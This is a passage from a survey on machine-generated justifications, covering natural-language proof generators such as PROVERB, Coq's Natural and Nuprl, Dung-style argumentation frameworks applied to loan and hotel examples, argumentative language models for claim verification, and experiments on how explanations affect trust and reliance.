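In Huang's example, PROVERB presents the step from "a is in U" and "U is a subset of F" to "a is in F". It marks "a is in U" as "explicit" and marks both "U is a subset of F" and the definition of subset as "omit". A separate program then generates the sentence "Since a is an element of U, a is an element of F", which states only one of the three reasons for the conclusion.

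The sentence is a poor argument on its own, since being in one set doesn't generally put something in another. It works because the reader has recently learned that U is a subset of F. The missing premise is recoverable, meaning the reader can supply it correctly without consulting the formal proof. To do this, the reader has to know the premise already and be able to tell that it is the one the step needs. PROVERB did nothing to check the second condition.

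Omitting premises can mislead a reader, as in "Since 7 is prime, 7 is odd." The omitted premises are that every prime other than 2 is odd and that 7 is not 2. A reader might instead assume that every prime is odd. Nothing would alert them to the mistake, because that premise also gives the right answer for 7, but they would wrongly conclude that 2 is odd. By the prediction standard described earlier, the omission is harmful even though the sentence is true.

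PROVERB's own sample output carries a similar risk. It proves that a subgroup U has the same unit element as the group F that contains it. A group is a set whose elements can be combined by an operation, as the integers can by addition. It has a unit element, which leaves other elements unchanged when combined with them (0 in this case), and each element has an inverse that cancels it. A subgroup is a group inside another group, with the same operation, such as the even numbers within the integers.

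In the argument, 1 is the unit of F and 1_U is the unit of U. For any element u of U, 1_U solves the equation u * X = u because it is the unit of U. The element 1 also solves it, because u is in F and 1 is the unit of F. In a group, such an equation has only one solution, so 1_U and 1 are the same element.

PROVERB presented this proof in 15 sentences. The fifth states that u * 1_U = u by the definition of unit element, but omits the two premises, that u is in U and that 1_U is the unit of U. Both appear a few sentences earlier, but a careless reader might instead supply the premise that 1_U is the unit of F, from which the equation also follows. That premise is the theorem's conclusion, so a sound proof would seem circular.

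PROVERB could not predict this. It measured how recently the text had mentioned a premise by counting the steps presented since then, a method Huang called ad hoc, and it recognised hints by matching keywords. "Unit" was the keyword for both the definition of unit element and any statement that something was a unit, although this theorem is about two units.

Still, omissions do less harm in proofs than in most justifications. Readers of a proof expect to check each step, so when they find a gap they know to look for the missing premise, which the text has usually already stated. The loan applicant whose letter mentions only her repayments has no such reason to look for other factors, and the letter doesn't state them.

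Huang judged the output still tedious and inflexible compared with a typical textbook. PROVERB represented which steps depended on which, but not how important each step was. In the sample, the sentence establishing that F is a semigroup, a minor technical point, has the same weight as the one applying the uniqueness of solutions, which is the key to the proof.

### The finished proof or the commands that built it

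PROVERB had only small steps, so it had to construct larger ones from them. Proof assistants often have both kinds of step. In Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, the user usually builds a proof with tactics. A tactic is a command that runs a small program, which either combines many primitive inferences into a large one or searches for a way to prove the current goal. Coq then stores the finished proof as a proof term, a single formal expression that contains all of the proof's inferences.

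In *Extracting text from proofs*, Coscoy, Kahn and Théry (1995) generated text from the proof term rather than from the tactics, which were also available. According to Holland-Minkley and colleagues, they avoided the tactics because a tactic may use trial and error or establish facts that the final proof doesn't need, and because tactics differ between proof assistants and change as developers improve them. But Coscoy and his co-authors conceded that the tactics contained valuable information about the reasoning.

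Suppose a tactic tries three lemmas (theorems already proved) and only the third works. The user's script records where the tactic ran, but not which lemma succeeded. The proof term contains the successful lemma, but doesn't show that there was a search or what the user was trying to achieve. The proof term is therefore the better record of what establishes the theorem, while the strategy is easier to see in the script. Clancey had found the same division in MYCIN.

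Text generated from proof terms also had EXPOUND's problem of length. Coscoy later combined neighbouring steps of the same logical form into one sentence, but in general every small step still got its own sentence. The method nevertheless became a working feature of Coq. *Natural*, Coscoy's chapter of the Coq manual, documents a package that writes proofs in natural language. According to the manual's instructions for *Activating Natural*, users could print proofs in English or French, including a proof they were still working on.

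Holland-Minkley and colleagues took the opposite view in their work with Nuprl, a proof assistant from Cornell University whose designers had meant its tactics to mimic human reasoning. They reasoned that if each tactic step was about as large as a step in a human proof, a program could turn each one into a sentence without PROVERB's rebuilding.

To test this, they gave people 14 formal proofs of basic facts about integers and asked them to translate the proofs into English. Nine people took part, ranging from Nuprl experts to people who had never seen its language, though all had some familiarity with formal languages. Nobody had to translate every proof, and together they produced 52 translations with 352 sentences. The researchers then matched the steps in the formal proofs with the sentences, which gave 280 matches:

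| Nuprl steps to English sentences | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One step to one sentence | 180 | 64% |
| One step to two sentences | 52 | 19% |
| Two steps to one sentence | 23 | 8% |
| One step to three sentences | 12 | 4% |
| Three or four steps to one sentence | 8 | 3% |
| A step with no sentence, or a sentence with no step | 5 | 2% |

About half of the departures from a one-to-one correspondence came from case splits and analogies. People often wrote an extra sentence to announce that a proof would consider two cases, and when two cases worked the same way, they left out the repeated steps.

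Holland-Minkley and colleagues concluded that Nuprl's steps are approximately the size of human inferences. Their evidence falls short of that conclusion because the participants had the Nuprl proofs in front of them. Someone translating eight steps may well write roughly eight sentences, even if they would have written more or fewer when proving the theorem themselves. The researchers also chose simple theorems from a library designed to be readable. The study does show that people could put most tactic steps into a sentence or two, which was enough for building a generator.

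The generated text was much shorter than the primitive proof. One sample theorem concerns a kind of subtraction that stops at zero, so that 10 minus 3 is 7 but 3 minus 10 is 0. It states that subtracting b and then c from a gives the same result as subtracting b + c at once, where a and b are integers and c is a natural number. The user's proof has eight tactic steps, the primitive proof beneath it has 674 steps, and the generated English text has ten sentences.

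That text also shows that a tactic can hide part of the reasoning. Towards the end, the proof considers two cases, −c at most 0 and −c greater than 0. The second is impossible because a natural number is never negative, and a person would probably dismiss it in a few words. The tactic proof instead derives c = 0, which it can do because anything follows from contradictory assumptions, and then substitutes 0 for c. The English text omits both the fact that c = 0 and the fact that the case is impossible. It introduces the case and rewrites one equation as another, as if this were ordinary algebra. If c were negative, the rewriting could fail. For example, with a − b = −10 and c = −1, one side of the equation before the rewriting would be 1 and the other 0.

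A reader who remembers from the first sentence that c is a natural number can see that this case cannot occur, and so repair the argument. But the text contains no hint to look for a contradiction, and a reader who trusts it may believe a false identity. The theorem is true and the formal proof is valid, so checking either one would not reveal the problem.

Holland-Minkley and colleagues were more careful about other omissions. People often write that one case is "symmetric" or "similar" to another, and they wanted their program to do the same. It couldn't just compare the names of the tactics, because the same search tactic can find different primitive proofs on different occasions. They designed a test in which Nuprl would rerun the reasoning from one case on the other, and the text would call the cases analogous only if this succeeded. The program might miss some real analogies, which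 would make the text longer than necessary, but it would not claim a false one. The test checked that the omitted argument existed and worked, which is a stricter standard for omission than PROVERB's estimate of whether the reader would remember a premise.

They were less strict about the word "trivial". The program used it wherever the user had called Auto, a tactic that performs a simple automatic search, because they assumed that users call Auto only once a result has become obvious. This assumption concerns the habits of the people who wrote this library, and readers can infer little from it about how much reasoning Auto did or whether a new reader would find that reasoning easy.

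Holland-Minkley and colleagues ran their Nuprl generator on 37 proofs and judged all the output accurate and readable. They didn't test it on independent readers, and they still had to insert formulas and the names of lemmas by hand. The software for which Coscoy and his co-authors had first implemented their method fell out of use, and its last version, from 2003, requires an old version of Coq. *Coqatoo* (2017) revived text generation for Coq and shared the Nuprl generator's main idea of starting from the user's high-level proof.

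### Adjusting the detail to the reader

PROVERB and the Nuprl generator each produced one version of a proof for all readers. Alexoudi, Zinn and Bundy (2004), in *English Summaries of Mathematical Proofs*, objected that such a text might be too advanced for a novice and too elementary for an expert. This mismatch can affect whether readers understand the proof, because their ability to fill in what it omits depends on what they already know. A first-year student may be unable to supply the definition of a subgroup, which a mathematician would fill in without noticing.

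Armin Fiedler, who had implemented part of PROVERB, addressed this in P.rex, an interactive proof explainer he presented in 2001. P.rex worked from a proof that could hold several justifications for the same line, at different levels of abstraction. It also kept a model of what the user knew, and for each step it chose the most abstract justification that the user was likely to understand according to that model. If the user interrupted to complain that a step was too difficult or too detailed, P.rex explained it again at another level and revised the model.

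P.rex could correct its estimate of the user's knowledge during the conversation, whereas Wallis and Shortliffe's medical prototype relied on the expertise a user claimed. A user who could not recover an omitted step could ask for it, and P.rex answered from the same stored proof. But the user had to realise that something was missing, and someone who had filled a gap with a false claim such as "every prime is odd" would see no reason to ask.

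ClamNL, which Marianthi Alexoudi developed as an undergraduate project at the University of Edinburgh, selected the mathematically interesting steps. It worked with Clam, a program that plans proofs by induction. To prove by induction that something holds for every natural number, you show that it holds for 0 (the base case) and that if it holds for some number, it also holds for the next (the step case). Clam's plans already left out the lowest-level inferences.

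ClamNL used fixed rules to select the interesting parts of a proof. It kept the kind of induction, the induction variable, the starting point and result of the base case, and the hypothesis and conclusion of the step case. It left out axioms, low-level methods, and rewriting that didn't change a formula. For some steps it kept only part of the content, such as the one new assumption in a long list of old ones. The text ended with a table of all the axioms used in the proof, but readers couldn't tell where each one was used.

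The user could also choose how much detail the text gave. If a proof relied on other theorems, ClamNL could include their proofs or assume that they held. The standard proof that x + y = y + x, for instance, needs two smaller facts about addition, each proved by induction. For this theorem, ClamNL produced a short summary, an intermediate proof and a detailed one. Alexoudi and colleagues described the summary as an account of how to prove the theorem, rather than a proof.

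Mathematicians routinely cite theorems without proving them, and leaving out those proofs is one of the safest omissions. The assumed theorem is named in the text, so the reader doesn't have to guess, and ClamNL also made a fuller version available. Leaving out an "uninteresting" step is riskier for the reader, because it relies on someone else's view of what is obvious. Alexoudi and colleagues recognised this and hoped to let users define what they found interesting.

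The researchers tried ClamNL's output on a small group of Clam experts and other people with varying mathematical backgrounds. The participants found the proofs readable and close to textbook style. Most felt that each version contained the right amount of information for its level, though some would have liked more steps removed. The researchers noted that the group was too small for statistics. They asked only for opinions and didn't have anyone fill in an omitted step, so the results don't show whether the participants could have recovered what ClamNL left out.

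### Proofs that could pass for a person's

Mohan Ganesalingam and Timothy Gowers instead wrote a prover that reasoned in ways a person might, so that its proofs would need much less rebuilding to be readable. It solved elementary problems, mostly about metric spaces, which are sets with a notion of distance. To get human-style write-ups, they had to restrict the program to much narrower methods than modern provers use, and it solved nothing that existing automatic provers could not.

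In 2013 Gowers tested the write-ups on readers of his blog. He posted several simple theorems, each with three proofs, and asked for comments on the writing without mentioning that a program had written any of them. He then revealed that one proof in each set was the program's and invited readers to vote on which. About half of the votes were correct, compared with the third expected from random guessing, so readers could detect some difference, but many mistook a person's proof for the program's.

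The vote tested the program's writing style. To make readers hesitate, the program had to leave out roughly what a person would leave out and connect its sentences naturally, which EXPOUND's step-by-step templates did not do. The problems made this somewhat easier, since there are a limited number of ways to write up a routine exercise. Because the voters were readers of a mathematician's blog, the result gives little evidence about whether a beginner could have followed the proofs.

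The vote did not test whether the write-ups were faithful to the program's reasoning. A program that found each proof by resolution, then looked up and printed a textbook proof of the same theorem, would probably have fooled at least as many voters. A language model putting another program's proof into informal prose might have done the same. A complete and faithful printout of Nuprl's 674 primitive steps would have fooled nobody. Ganesalingam and Gowers had good grounds, from how they had built the program, for thinking that their text matched its reasoning, but a voter could have confirmed the match only by comparing the write-up with a record of the program's steps.

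## Justifications built from arguments and counterarguments, 1995 to 2026

New information can overturn most decisions about people, whereas a valid proof still holds however many axioms are added. A lender may have good reason to refuse a loan on Monday and none on Tuesday, after the applicant's bank sends a missing document. Monday's refusal was still a reasonable conclusion from an incomplete file. Unlike a proof, a faithful justification for such a decision may need to include the objections to the conclusion and how they were resolved.

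In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided an argument into six parts, including one for objections. In a loan case, the claim might be that the lender should refuse, and the data might be that repayments would take 45% of the applicant's income. The warrant links the data to the claim, in this case by stating that people with repayments that high often default. Backing, such as the lender's records of past loans, supports the warrant. A qualifier such as "presumably" shows how firmly the claim follows, and a rebuttal states the exceptions. MYCIN's rule about tetracycline was a warrant stored in the program without its backing.

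Toulmin's scheme describes the parts of a single argument but gives no procedure for settling a dispute among several. Dung wanted to formalise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) supplied a procedure that ignores the content of arguments and considers only which ones attack which.

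### Computing who has the last word

Dung's argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation of attack between them. It can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each argument and an arrow for each attack. Take a loan file with three arguments:

- **A:** Refuse the loan, because the repayments are too high for the applicant's income.
- **B:** The applicant has already repaid one of those debts, which brings the rest within the limit.
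- **C:** The applicant filed no proof of that repayment.

A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. For example, if B is the only attacker of A, and C attacks B, then the set containing C defends A. What Dung calls the grounded extension is the set reached by starting with the empty set, finding the arguments it defends, and repeating with the result until nothing changes.

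| Round | Set at the start | Arguments it defends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | C, which has no attackers |
| 2 | C | C, and also A, because C attacks A's only attacker |
| 3 | A and C | A and C, so the procedure stops |

The grounded extension contains A and C, so the refusal stands and the applicant's objection fails.

The lender could now truthfully write "refused because repayments are too high". But suppose the applicant sends in a receipt, which adds a fourth argument, D, that attacks C. The procedure now accepts D in the first round and B in the second, and then stops. A is no longer accepted, although its content hasn't changed. If the lender grants every loan that it has no accepted reason to refuse, the applicant gets the money. The missing proof was therefore a decisive factor that the short letter left out.

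The arrow from C to B reflects a policy that applicants must prove their repayments. If the lender had to check with the other bank instead, C would not counter B, and the refusal would fail. The framework does not justify this policy, because Dung's method takes the arrows as given.

After the receipt arrives, the applicant might also ask why the lender changed its decision. In *Change in quantitative bipolar argumentation*, Kampik, Čyras and Alarcón (2024) treat this as a separate problem, that of explaining the difference between the conclusions an agent drew at two times.

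The grounded extension accepts neither side of an unresolved conflict. In Dung's example, Richard Nixon was a Republican, which suggests he was not a pacifist, and a Quaker, which suggests he was. The two arguments attack each other, so the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defined preferred extensions, which are maximal sets of arguments that contain no internal attacks and defend all their members. The Nixon example has two, one for each view. A rule for deciding which arguments stand is called a semantics, and the same graph can give "undecided" under one semantics and "either view is defensible" under another. A justification that doesn't identify the semantics may therefore leave out part of how the system decided.

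### What a justification can leave out

A real loan file would hold far more than four arguments, but the letter could leave out most of them. Argument A and every argument from which a chain of attacks leads to A form a group that no outside argument attacks. A semantics satisfies directionality if deleting everything outside such a group never changes the verdicts inside it. *The Principle-Based Approach to Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (van der Torre and Vesic, 2017) lists grounded and preferred semantics among those that satisfy this principle. Under either one, the lender can ignore an argument unrelated to the loan. The lender can also ignore an argument that A attacks, such as one for setting the money aside, unless a chain of attacks leads from it back to A.

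Stable semantics does not satisfy directionality. It accepts a set of arguments only if they do not attack each other or themselves and together attack every argument outside the set. In the original loan file, A and C together qualify, because C attacks B. Suppose a clerk then adds a note that reads "disregard this note", which attacks only itself. No stable extension can include the note, and no other argument attacks it, so the file no longer has a stable extension to support the refusal, even though the note has nothing to do with the loan.

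Semi-stable semantics always gives a result, but it can fail less visibly. It considers sets whose arguments don't attack one another and which contain exactly the arguments they defend, then picks the sets that settle as much of the graph as possible. Suppose two valuers contradict each other about whether a house is worth enough to secure a loan. Semi-stable semantics treats their views as equally defensible. But if the second valuer's report also refutes the clerk's note, accepting that report settles one more argument, so the semantics now accepts only the second valuer's view. A faithful justification from this lender would have to mention the note, even though it looks absurd, because the outcome depended on it.

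Directionality also applies to graphs whose arguments have numerical strengths. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) calls it a very weak assumption for such graphs and notes that every scoring method in a broad family called modular semantics satisfies it.

Some arguments can be left out even though they have a path to the conclusion. *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation* (Fan and Toni, 2015) describes an agent choosing among a student hall at Imperial College, the John Howard Hotel and the Ritz. Two objections attack the choice of the hall: why not the John Howard, and why not the Ritz? The agent can answer the first by saying that the John Howard is not quiet, the second by saying that the Ritz is fully booked, or both by saying that neither hotel is cheap. The agent also believes that London has good public transport, which is true but has no bearing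 on the choice.

A set of arguments is admissible if it has no internal attacks and defends all its members. An admissible set can still include arguments that don't help explain the decision, such as the remark about public transport. Fan and Toni define a related admissible set, in which every member must also defend one chosen argument, directly or through a chain of defences. The hall has five such sets. The two that cannot be made smaller are the hall with "neither is cheap", and the hall with "not quiet" and "fully booked". The largest contains the hall and all three replies.

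Each of the five is enough to justify the choice, but some are better than others for predicting when the choice would change. The table is based on a reader who, like those in the earlier loan example, expects the choice to stand if and only if all the cited replies are true.

| Replies cited | Mistakes when one of the three replies is false (3 cases) | Mistakes over all 8 combinations |
|---|---|---|
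| Neither hotel is cheap | 1 | 1 |
| The John Howard is not quiet, and the Ritz is full | 2 | 3 |
| All three | 3 | 4 |

The fullest explanation does worst because it doesn't show how the reasons combine. Removing any single reply wouldn't change the decision, since the others would still support it. A reader would make no mistakes if told that the hall wins *either* because neither hotel is cheap *or* because one is noisy and the other is full.

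Borg and Bex (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, name these differences. A set of relevant arguments is sufficient for a conclusion if it has no internal attacks and defends the conclusion against every attacker. An argument is necessary if no admissible set contains the conclusion without it. In the loan file, C is both necessary and sufficient for the refusal. In the hotel case, "neither is cheap" is sufficient and so is the other pair, but none of the replies is necessary, so a letter limited to necessary reasons would give no reasons at all.

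An argument can fail for more than one reason. *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation* (Borg and Bex, 2024) gives the example of an argument with two accepted attackers. Either attacker is enough to defeat it, so neither is necessary. A loan applicant who learned of only one objection could resolve it and be refused again. Borg and Bex add that the two attackers may share a premise, which is then necessary even though neither attacker is. For example, if both objections rest on the same outdated bank statement, replacing the statement would remove both. The paper applies these ideas to an example based on a system used by the Netherlands Police, where choosing necessary or sufficient reasons reduces long explanations to their core.

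These methods for explaining why a conclusion stands select the arguments that defend it and leave out the objections. For the refused loan, Fan and Toni's set contains A and C but not B. From a letter based on this set, the applicant would learn that they had filed no proof of a repayment, but not which repayment or why it mattered. The dispute trees from which Fan and Toni compute their explanations include the objections. In such a tree, a proponent puts forward the conclusion, an opponent raises every attack on it, and the proponent has to answer each one. For the loan, the tree runs from A to B to C, and the letter should present the arguments in the same order.

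### Graphs that decide and graphs added afterwards

All of this assumes that the system used the graph to make its decision. *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021), a survey of explainable AI based on arguments, distinguishes systems that do so from those that decide by some other method and get a graph afterwards. One system of the first kind recommends films by weighing arguments for and against each. It did not recommend *Hulk* to a user called Ana because an argument against doing so remained undefeated. An explanation that reports this argument is faithful in the same way that MYCIN's traces were.

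Some of the graphs added afterwards match the original system exactly. Čyras and colleagues describe one for scheduling, in which each argument assigns a job to a machine and the attacks represent the constraints. An inefficient schedule corresponds to a set of arguments in which one argument attacks another, and that attack shows which two jobs to swap. The graph correctly explains what is wrong with the schedule but, like PROVERB's rebuilt proofs, does not necessarily show how a program arrived at it.

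Other graphs only approximate the system. Rago describes a way of extracting them that reverses the usual calculation, in which a program starts with attacks and supports and works out how strong each argument is. The reversed method starts with numbers from inside the model, such as the activation of a neuron, and treats them as strengths. It then labels a link "attack" or "support" according to whether the numbers behave as that label would require. In a program that summarises film reviews, praise for the acting might support a film that reviewers like overall but attack one they dislike, so the labels depend partly on the result they are supposed to explain.

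A graph like this needs to be tested for fidelity. A researcher could remove the input that an argument represents, run the model again and check whether its output changes as the graph implies. Rago reports that one method, which prunes a neural network before translating it into a graph, was more faithful than the alternatives its developers compared it with. But in 2024 Rago knew of no such translation for transformers, the networks behind language models, and suggested that it might be simpler to put the language model inside a system that reasons with arguments.

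### When a language model writes the arguments

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built a system of this kind, which judges whether a claim is true. It works in three steps:

1. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those, which makes seven arguments including the claim.
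2. The model gives each argument a score from 0 to 1 for how convincing it is. The claim gets a starting score too, either 0.5 or the model's own estimate.
3. A fixed formula called DF-QuAD combines the scores. If the claim's final strength is above 0.5, the system answers "true".

With *s* for an argument's starting score, *p* for the combined strength of its supporters and *a* for that of its attackers, the formula is

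strength = *s* + (1 − *s*)(*p* − *a*) if the supporters are stronger,

strength = *s* − *s*(*a* − *p*) if the attackers are.

If the attackers and supporters have equal combined strength, the score stays the same. Attackers with strengths *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on have a combined strength of 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…, and supporters' strengths combine in the same way.

Freedman and colleagues give the example of a claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The model gave a score of 0.85 to a supporting argument, that the works were once controversial, and 0.70 to an attacking argument about the lack of precise historical records. The claim's final score was 0.75, so the system classified it as true. The researchers present the graph as a faithful explanation of such verdicts because the arguments and the formula fully determine them.

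To finish at 0.75 under this formula, the claim must have started at about 0.71. The system would therefore have called it true without any arguments, and the attacking argument would have had to outscore the supporting one by roughly 0.3 to change the verdict. The graph includes the starting score, so the complete record is accurate. But a justification that presented only the two arguments would omit the score that most influenced the verdict.

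The accuracy results also suggest that the starting score often determined the system's decision. Freedman and colleagues tested seven language models on three sets of 500 claims, about common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medicine. They also tested GPT-4o on the medical claims, making 22 combinations of model and claim set. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than today's. In 21 of the 22 combinations, the simpler version of the system was less accurate when every claim started at 0.5, so that the arguments alone decided, than when the model estimated the starting score. The difference was as large as 14 percentage points. With the model's estimate, accuracy was always within 4 points of that achieved by simply asking the model how confident it was in the claim. This evidence is not conclusive, because two methods can be equally accurate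 and still disagree about particular claims.

Overall, the system was about as accurate as chain-of-thought prompting. Freedman and colleagues argue that it is more faithful, because a chain of thought need not reflect how the model reached its answer. They are right about the last of the three steps, because the formula is public, it always gives the same result for the same scores, and anyone can redo the calculation by hand.

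However, the formula uses only the arguments' scores and how the arguments are connected, not their text. If someone replaced the argument about controversy with gibberish and kept its score at 0.85, the verdict on Kepler would be the same. An argument's text can affect the verdict only through the scores, which the language model assigns without explanation. If an argument has no attackers or supporters, its final strength is the score the model gave it. The model also selects which arguments to write, so a consideration can influence the model without appearing in the graph.

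Suppose a lender uses such a system, and the language model gives lower scores to arguments in favour of applicants from certain postcodes. The graph for a refused applicant would contain sensible arguments on both sides, with those in her favour scored rather low. It would show the scores the system used, but the postcode would not appear in it. An auditor could not detect the postcode's influence from the graph alone, and would have to change the postcode, rerun the whole system and compare the scores. MYCIN had a milder form of the same problem, since its traces reported certainty factors faithfully without showing why the experts had chosen them.

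Still, people can dispute specific parts of the graph. In one case, the system wrongly rejected a claim because the model had scored a fallacious attacking argument at 0.9. When a user lowered the score to 0.5, the verdict changed to "true". Freedman and colleagues say that such a change is guaranteed to have "a measurable effect on the output", but for DF-QuAD they prove only that raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's strength, and that raising the score of an argument on the other side never increases it. The change may have no effect. For instance, if one attacker has a strength of 1, the combined attack is 1 whatever the other attackers' scores are, so a user could refute all the others without changing the result. Freedman and colleagues note that a different formula, the quadratic energy model, satisfies stricter versions of these guarantees.

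### Whether people read the graphs the same way

A graph can record a decision faithfully and still mislead readers whose conclusions differ from those that follow under the formal semantics. The refused loan, where C attacks B and B attacks A, follows a pattern that Iyad Rahwan and colleagues tested in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (2010). In one of their examples, a car will stop because its battery is dead. The objection is that someone changed the battery that day, and the reply is that the garage was closed. People became less confident in the first conclusion when they read the objection, and the reply restored only part of their confidence.

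Under grounded semantics, the reply restores the conclusion completely. DF-QuAD restores it only partly, which is closer to what people did. If all three arguments start at 0.8, A has a strength of 0.8 on its own, 0.16 once B attacks it, and 0.67 after C attacks B. This supports scored graphs as a description of human judgement, though it doesn't show that the particular numbers are right.

A pattern this simple can't separate most of the semantics that researchers have proposed. Marcos Cramer and Mathieu Guillaume used harder patterns in the study behind *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (2019). They wrote 12 sets of three to eight arguments around a fictional scenario, and showed people the text with a drawing of which arguments attacked which. Grounded semantics and the less familiar CF2 semantics predicted people's judgements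 best. Some participants seemed to follow a simple, cautious strategy that grounded semantics predicted very well, while CF2 mostly predicted the answers of others who worked harder.

Grounded semantics and CF2 differ when arguments attack each other in a circle. Suppose Ann says that Ben is lying, Ben says that Carl is lying, and Carl says that Ann is lying. All three contradict Dan's alibi, which is the only objection to the evidence that Dan was in the office. Grounded semantics leaves everything undecided, because no witness can be defended. CF2 treats each witness in turn as the truthful one. Each time, that witness contradicts the alibi, so the evidence against Dan stands. Many people would probably reason that way, but Fan and Toni's method could not explain the conclusion, because it explains only arguments that belong to some admissible set and the evidence against Dan does not belong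 to one.

CF2 does satisfy directionality, and *SCF2* (2019) argues that any semantics meant to match what people would consider a rational judgement should do so. But the evidence for any particular semantics is limited. According to the technical report, all the existing experiments compare a single status for each argument, such as accepted or undecided, and so ignore which arguments can be accepted together. Cramer and Guillaume's participants could also see the arrows, which someone reading a letter cannot.

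Prose can easily blur the role an argument plays. Rago notes that, in user studies, people distinguished between supporting an argument and defending it by attacking its attacker. In the loan file, the missing proof of repayment is a defence. It answers an objection but has no bearing on whether the repayments are too high. If the refusal letter listed "high repayments" and "no proof of repayment" as two separate reasons, the applicant might think she would have been refused for the missing paperwork even if her repayments had been low.

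## What experiments show about explanations and trust, 1995 to 2026

The researchers who built expert systems disagreed about whether a program should print the rules it had applied, give the reasons behind them, or describe its strategy. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) compared all three in a laboratory, where twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of an auditing system. Explanations made the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justification did the most to change their attitudes towards the system. Ye and Johnson used "justification" only for the reasons behind a rule, such as the harm that tetracycline does to children's teeth.

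In this experiment, unlike the 1981 physician survey, professionals responded to a system's actual output. The results support Clancey's and Swartout's view that users need more than a trace. But users can also accept bad advice. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to hold in other fields where, as in auditing, decisions rest on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. People in such fields who become more willing to accept a system's advice can't easily find out whether their decisions have improved.

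### Trust, acceptance and appropriate reliance

Stated trust is how much people say they trust a system, usually in a questionnaire. Acceptance is how often they follow its advice. Appropriate reliance, unlike these two measures, depends on whether the advice is right.

Suppose an adviser makes 100 recommendations and 80 are right. The figures below are invented. The last column shows the number of right recommendations a person accepts plus the number of wrong ones the person rejects.

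| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Appropriate responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Persuasive explanation | 76 | 18 | 94 | 78 |
| Explanation that exposes mistakes | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 |

People accept advice most often when it comes with the persuasive explanation, which seems to help because appropriate responses rise from 70 to 78 in 100. But accepting all the advice unread would produce 80. The apparent benefit comes entirely from deferring to an adviser who is usually right. If the adviser were right only 40 times in 100 and people accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, the persuasive explanation would reduce appropriate responses from 60 to 44.

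In many early studies where explanations seemed to help, people decided more accurately with an AI system than alone, but the AI alone was more accurate still. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies of AI explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Bansal and colleagues therefore proposed a harder test, complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

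Appropriate reliance is an imperfect measure too. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the advice counts as appropriate in only one case, although nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld prefer to measure what they call strategy-graded reliance, which is whether people defer to the AI when they have good reason to expect it to do better than they would.

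People can also reject bad advice without knowing the right answer. In another of their examples, two people use an image classifier that is right only 10% of the time, and both can always tell when it is wrong. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. With the classifier, Avery reaches 82% and Blake 55%, although both rely on it almost perfectly. Studies therefore also need to report how accurate the final decisions are.

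### Truthful highlights, random highlights and empty reasons

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied the fidelity of explanations directly. Their participants played a social media administrator looking for offensive tweets. Each person classified 15 tweets alone, then classified the same 15, presented as "very similar" tweets, while seeing a program's predictions. The program was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. It highlighted the four words that had most influenced its prediction for some participants, four random words for others, and nothing for the rest. Of 327 participants, 286 gave valid responses.

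To check that the truthful highlights were in fact truthful, the researchers deleted all the words that weren't highlighted and ran the program again. It made the same prediction as before at least 97% of the time with the truthful highlights, but only 72–77% of the time with the random ones. Guessing would have matched about 50% of the time.

The researchers measured stated trust with a 19-item questionnaire. They measured trust in behaviour by how often people who had a correct answer and were given a wrong prediction switched to the prediction.

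| Program's accuracy | Highlights | Average stated trust | Followed the program into a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Truthful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Truthful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Truthful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

Stated trust depended mainly on the program's accuracy. Truthful highlights never raised it, and random highlights clearly lowered it for the 76% accurate program. With the most accurate program, people who saw no highlights reported the most trust but were the least likely to follow the program when it was wrong. People who saw truthful highlights were the most likely to follow it when it was wrong.

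That last result is fragile because the 36% and the 6% are based on very few decisions. A program that is 97% accurate makes at most about one mistake in 15 tweets, and each condition had only about 32 people. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural measure ambiguous and highly variable. Still, the table contains no evidence that truthful explanations protected people from wrong predictions.

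The experiment also compared faithful explanations with random words, and people may have rated the program lower because the random words looked odd. Explanations that are convincing but unfaithful are more worrying, and Papenmeier and colleagues left those for later research.

Research on empty explanations goes back to *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). In the best known of their three field experiments, someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the person gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the person gave a real reason, 94% agreed, and 93% agreed when the reason was the empty "because I have to make copies". Langer and colleagues concluded that people often comply automatically when a request has the form of an explanation.

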